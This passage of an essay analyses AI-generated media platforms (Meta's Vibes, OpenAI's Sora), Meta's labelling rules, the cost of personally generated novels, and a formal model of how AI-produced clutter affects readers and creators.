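Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of entirely AI-generated clips, inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. By February 2026 it was testing Vibes as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). In July it announced new generators in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. OpenAI launched the Sora app, which resembled TikTok, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, OpenAI closed it while cutting "side projects" that needed too many servers,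 so the closure may be temporary.

The main reason for a platform to generate its own videos is probably that users will spend more time on the app or pay for the tools. The platform would also avoid sharing advertising income with creators, but creators earn only a few cents per 1,000 views from Shorts. It would save money only if it could generate a clip that gets 1,000 views for less than that, and Sora's closure suggests that good video costs more.

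Meta still has reasons to limit some AI works. On 2 December 2026 it said that Facebook and Instagram would require labels on realistic AI images, video and sound, and would limit the reach of unlabelled posts. They would also stop recommending an account to new users if it repeatedly broke the rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, points out that the rule exempts obviously unreal works, such as animated dramas about cruel fruit. The rule addresses deception, so a producer can still post any number of poor videos if they are correctly labelled.

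Google's Panda update is a weak guide to how platforms like Meta's will act. Google wanted fewer content-farm pages in its results, whereas Meta wants users both to trust what they see and to make more AI works.

### Works that people make for themselves

Readers can use generative AI to get works made only for themselves, whereas nobody commissioned private articles from eHow. A reader who wants another novel about a lighthouse keeper who solves murders can ask for one and never publish it.

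It is hard to say how many people will want to generate their own works. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* uses a rule of thumb that 90 percent of users only consume, 9 percent edit or distribute, and 1 percent create. The essay describes Vibes as compelling to watch but Sora as soon tiresome. If the rule holds, most people will keep choosing from what others have made, and personal works will remain a hobby. But it may not hold for generative AI, because it describes a world in which making things takes effort, and asking for a story can take less effort than searching a shop for one.

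The cost is already low enough for enthusiasts. Extra training on one author's books had a median cost of about $78, and generating each 100,000 words after that cost about $3. Ten 100,000-word novels in a favourite author's style would cost about $108, or roughly $11 each, if the reader accepted unedited text.

Works that people generate for themselves would avoid most of the problems described in this history. They earn no advertising revenue or royalties, so their makers have no metric to maximize, and they don't clutter other people's search results. They could still take readers from existing authors. That loss would be almost invisible, because nobody can count the novels people generate at home instead of buying one, whereas a platform can count the AI books in its shop. Private works also can't become hits that friends talk about, which may limit their appeal, since people in the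 Music Lab experiments cared what others were playing.

### A model of clutter

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of what readers gained from AI books left out the cost of searching through them. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, build that cost into a model in which every AI work makes it harder to find anything else. A buyer's benefit from a work is

*U* = *θq* − *p* − *β* ln(1 + *ηD*)

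Here *q* is the work's quality, *θ* is how much the buyer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. *D* is the volume of AI works on the market, *η* sets the scale, and *β* is how much the clutter bothers buyers.

Suppose a human-written novel is worth 5 to a reader and costs 3, so the reader gains 2 when there are no AI works. With *η* = 1, the gain changes as follows:

| Volume of AI works (*D*) | Reader's gain if *β* = 0.5 | Reader's gain if *β* = 2 |
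|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.31 | −0.77 (stops buying) |
| 9 | 0.85 | −2.61 (stops buying) |

A reader who strongly dislikes clutter gives up on novels, even though the novel is as good as before. Other readers gain because AI works are cheap. In the main simulation, AI costs 5 percent as much as human work and reaches at most 65 percent of its quality. The share of consumers who buy something rises from 14 to 48 percent, and consumer surplus roughly quadruples. If clutter bothers people more than in the main simulation, total welfare first rises as AI spreads and then falls.

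The model predicts a gap in the middle of the market. Creators whose work would be only slightly better than AI's can't charge enough extra to cover their costs, so they adopt AI or quit. This leaves cheap AI works and a smaller number of excellent human ones. In a simulation with 50 human creators, nearly all disappear at first, then their number recovers to 18 percent of the original.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Zhang and Zhang chose a value of *β* that makes welfare rise and then fall, and searched for settings in which some human creators survive. The predicted gap also depends on the limit on AI quality, which the blind comparisons suggest is already too low for short passages.

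The formula's treatment of clutter is questionable too. It counts only AI works, so a million bad articles by Demand Media's freelancers would have added no clutter. It also makes each extra AI work less harmful than the last, so the tax Zhang and Zhang propose, *βη* ÷ (1 + *ηD*) per work, would fall as the number of AI works grew. Search might instead get sharply worse once there are too many works for a platform's filters to handle. And *β* stays fixed within each run, although a platform can reduce it with better filters. The model is most useful for showing that the answer depends on *β*, which no one has measured.

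### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about payment carry over best, because a shared pool divides money the same way whether a person or a model wrote the pages. Paying creators from each subscriber's own fee would therefore still be a useful defence against fake listeners.

Google's Panda update is a less helpful precedent because Google never had to decide whether to demote a good article for being cheap to produce. A platform can demote works that readers dislike, but this won't remove AI novels that readers enjoy. Authors who want protection from those novels need the platform to treat works differently according to how they were made, or courts to make AI companies pay for what they used.

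Demand Media's decline may also be falsely reassuring. The company depended on Google, whereas anyone with a few dollars can use generative AI. If a platform closes one producer's account, others can start the same business the next day, and people who generate stories for themselves don't need an account with the platform.
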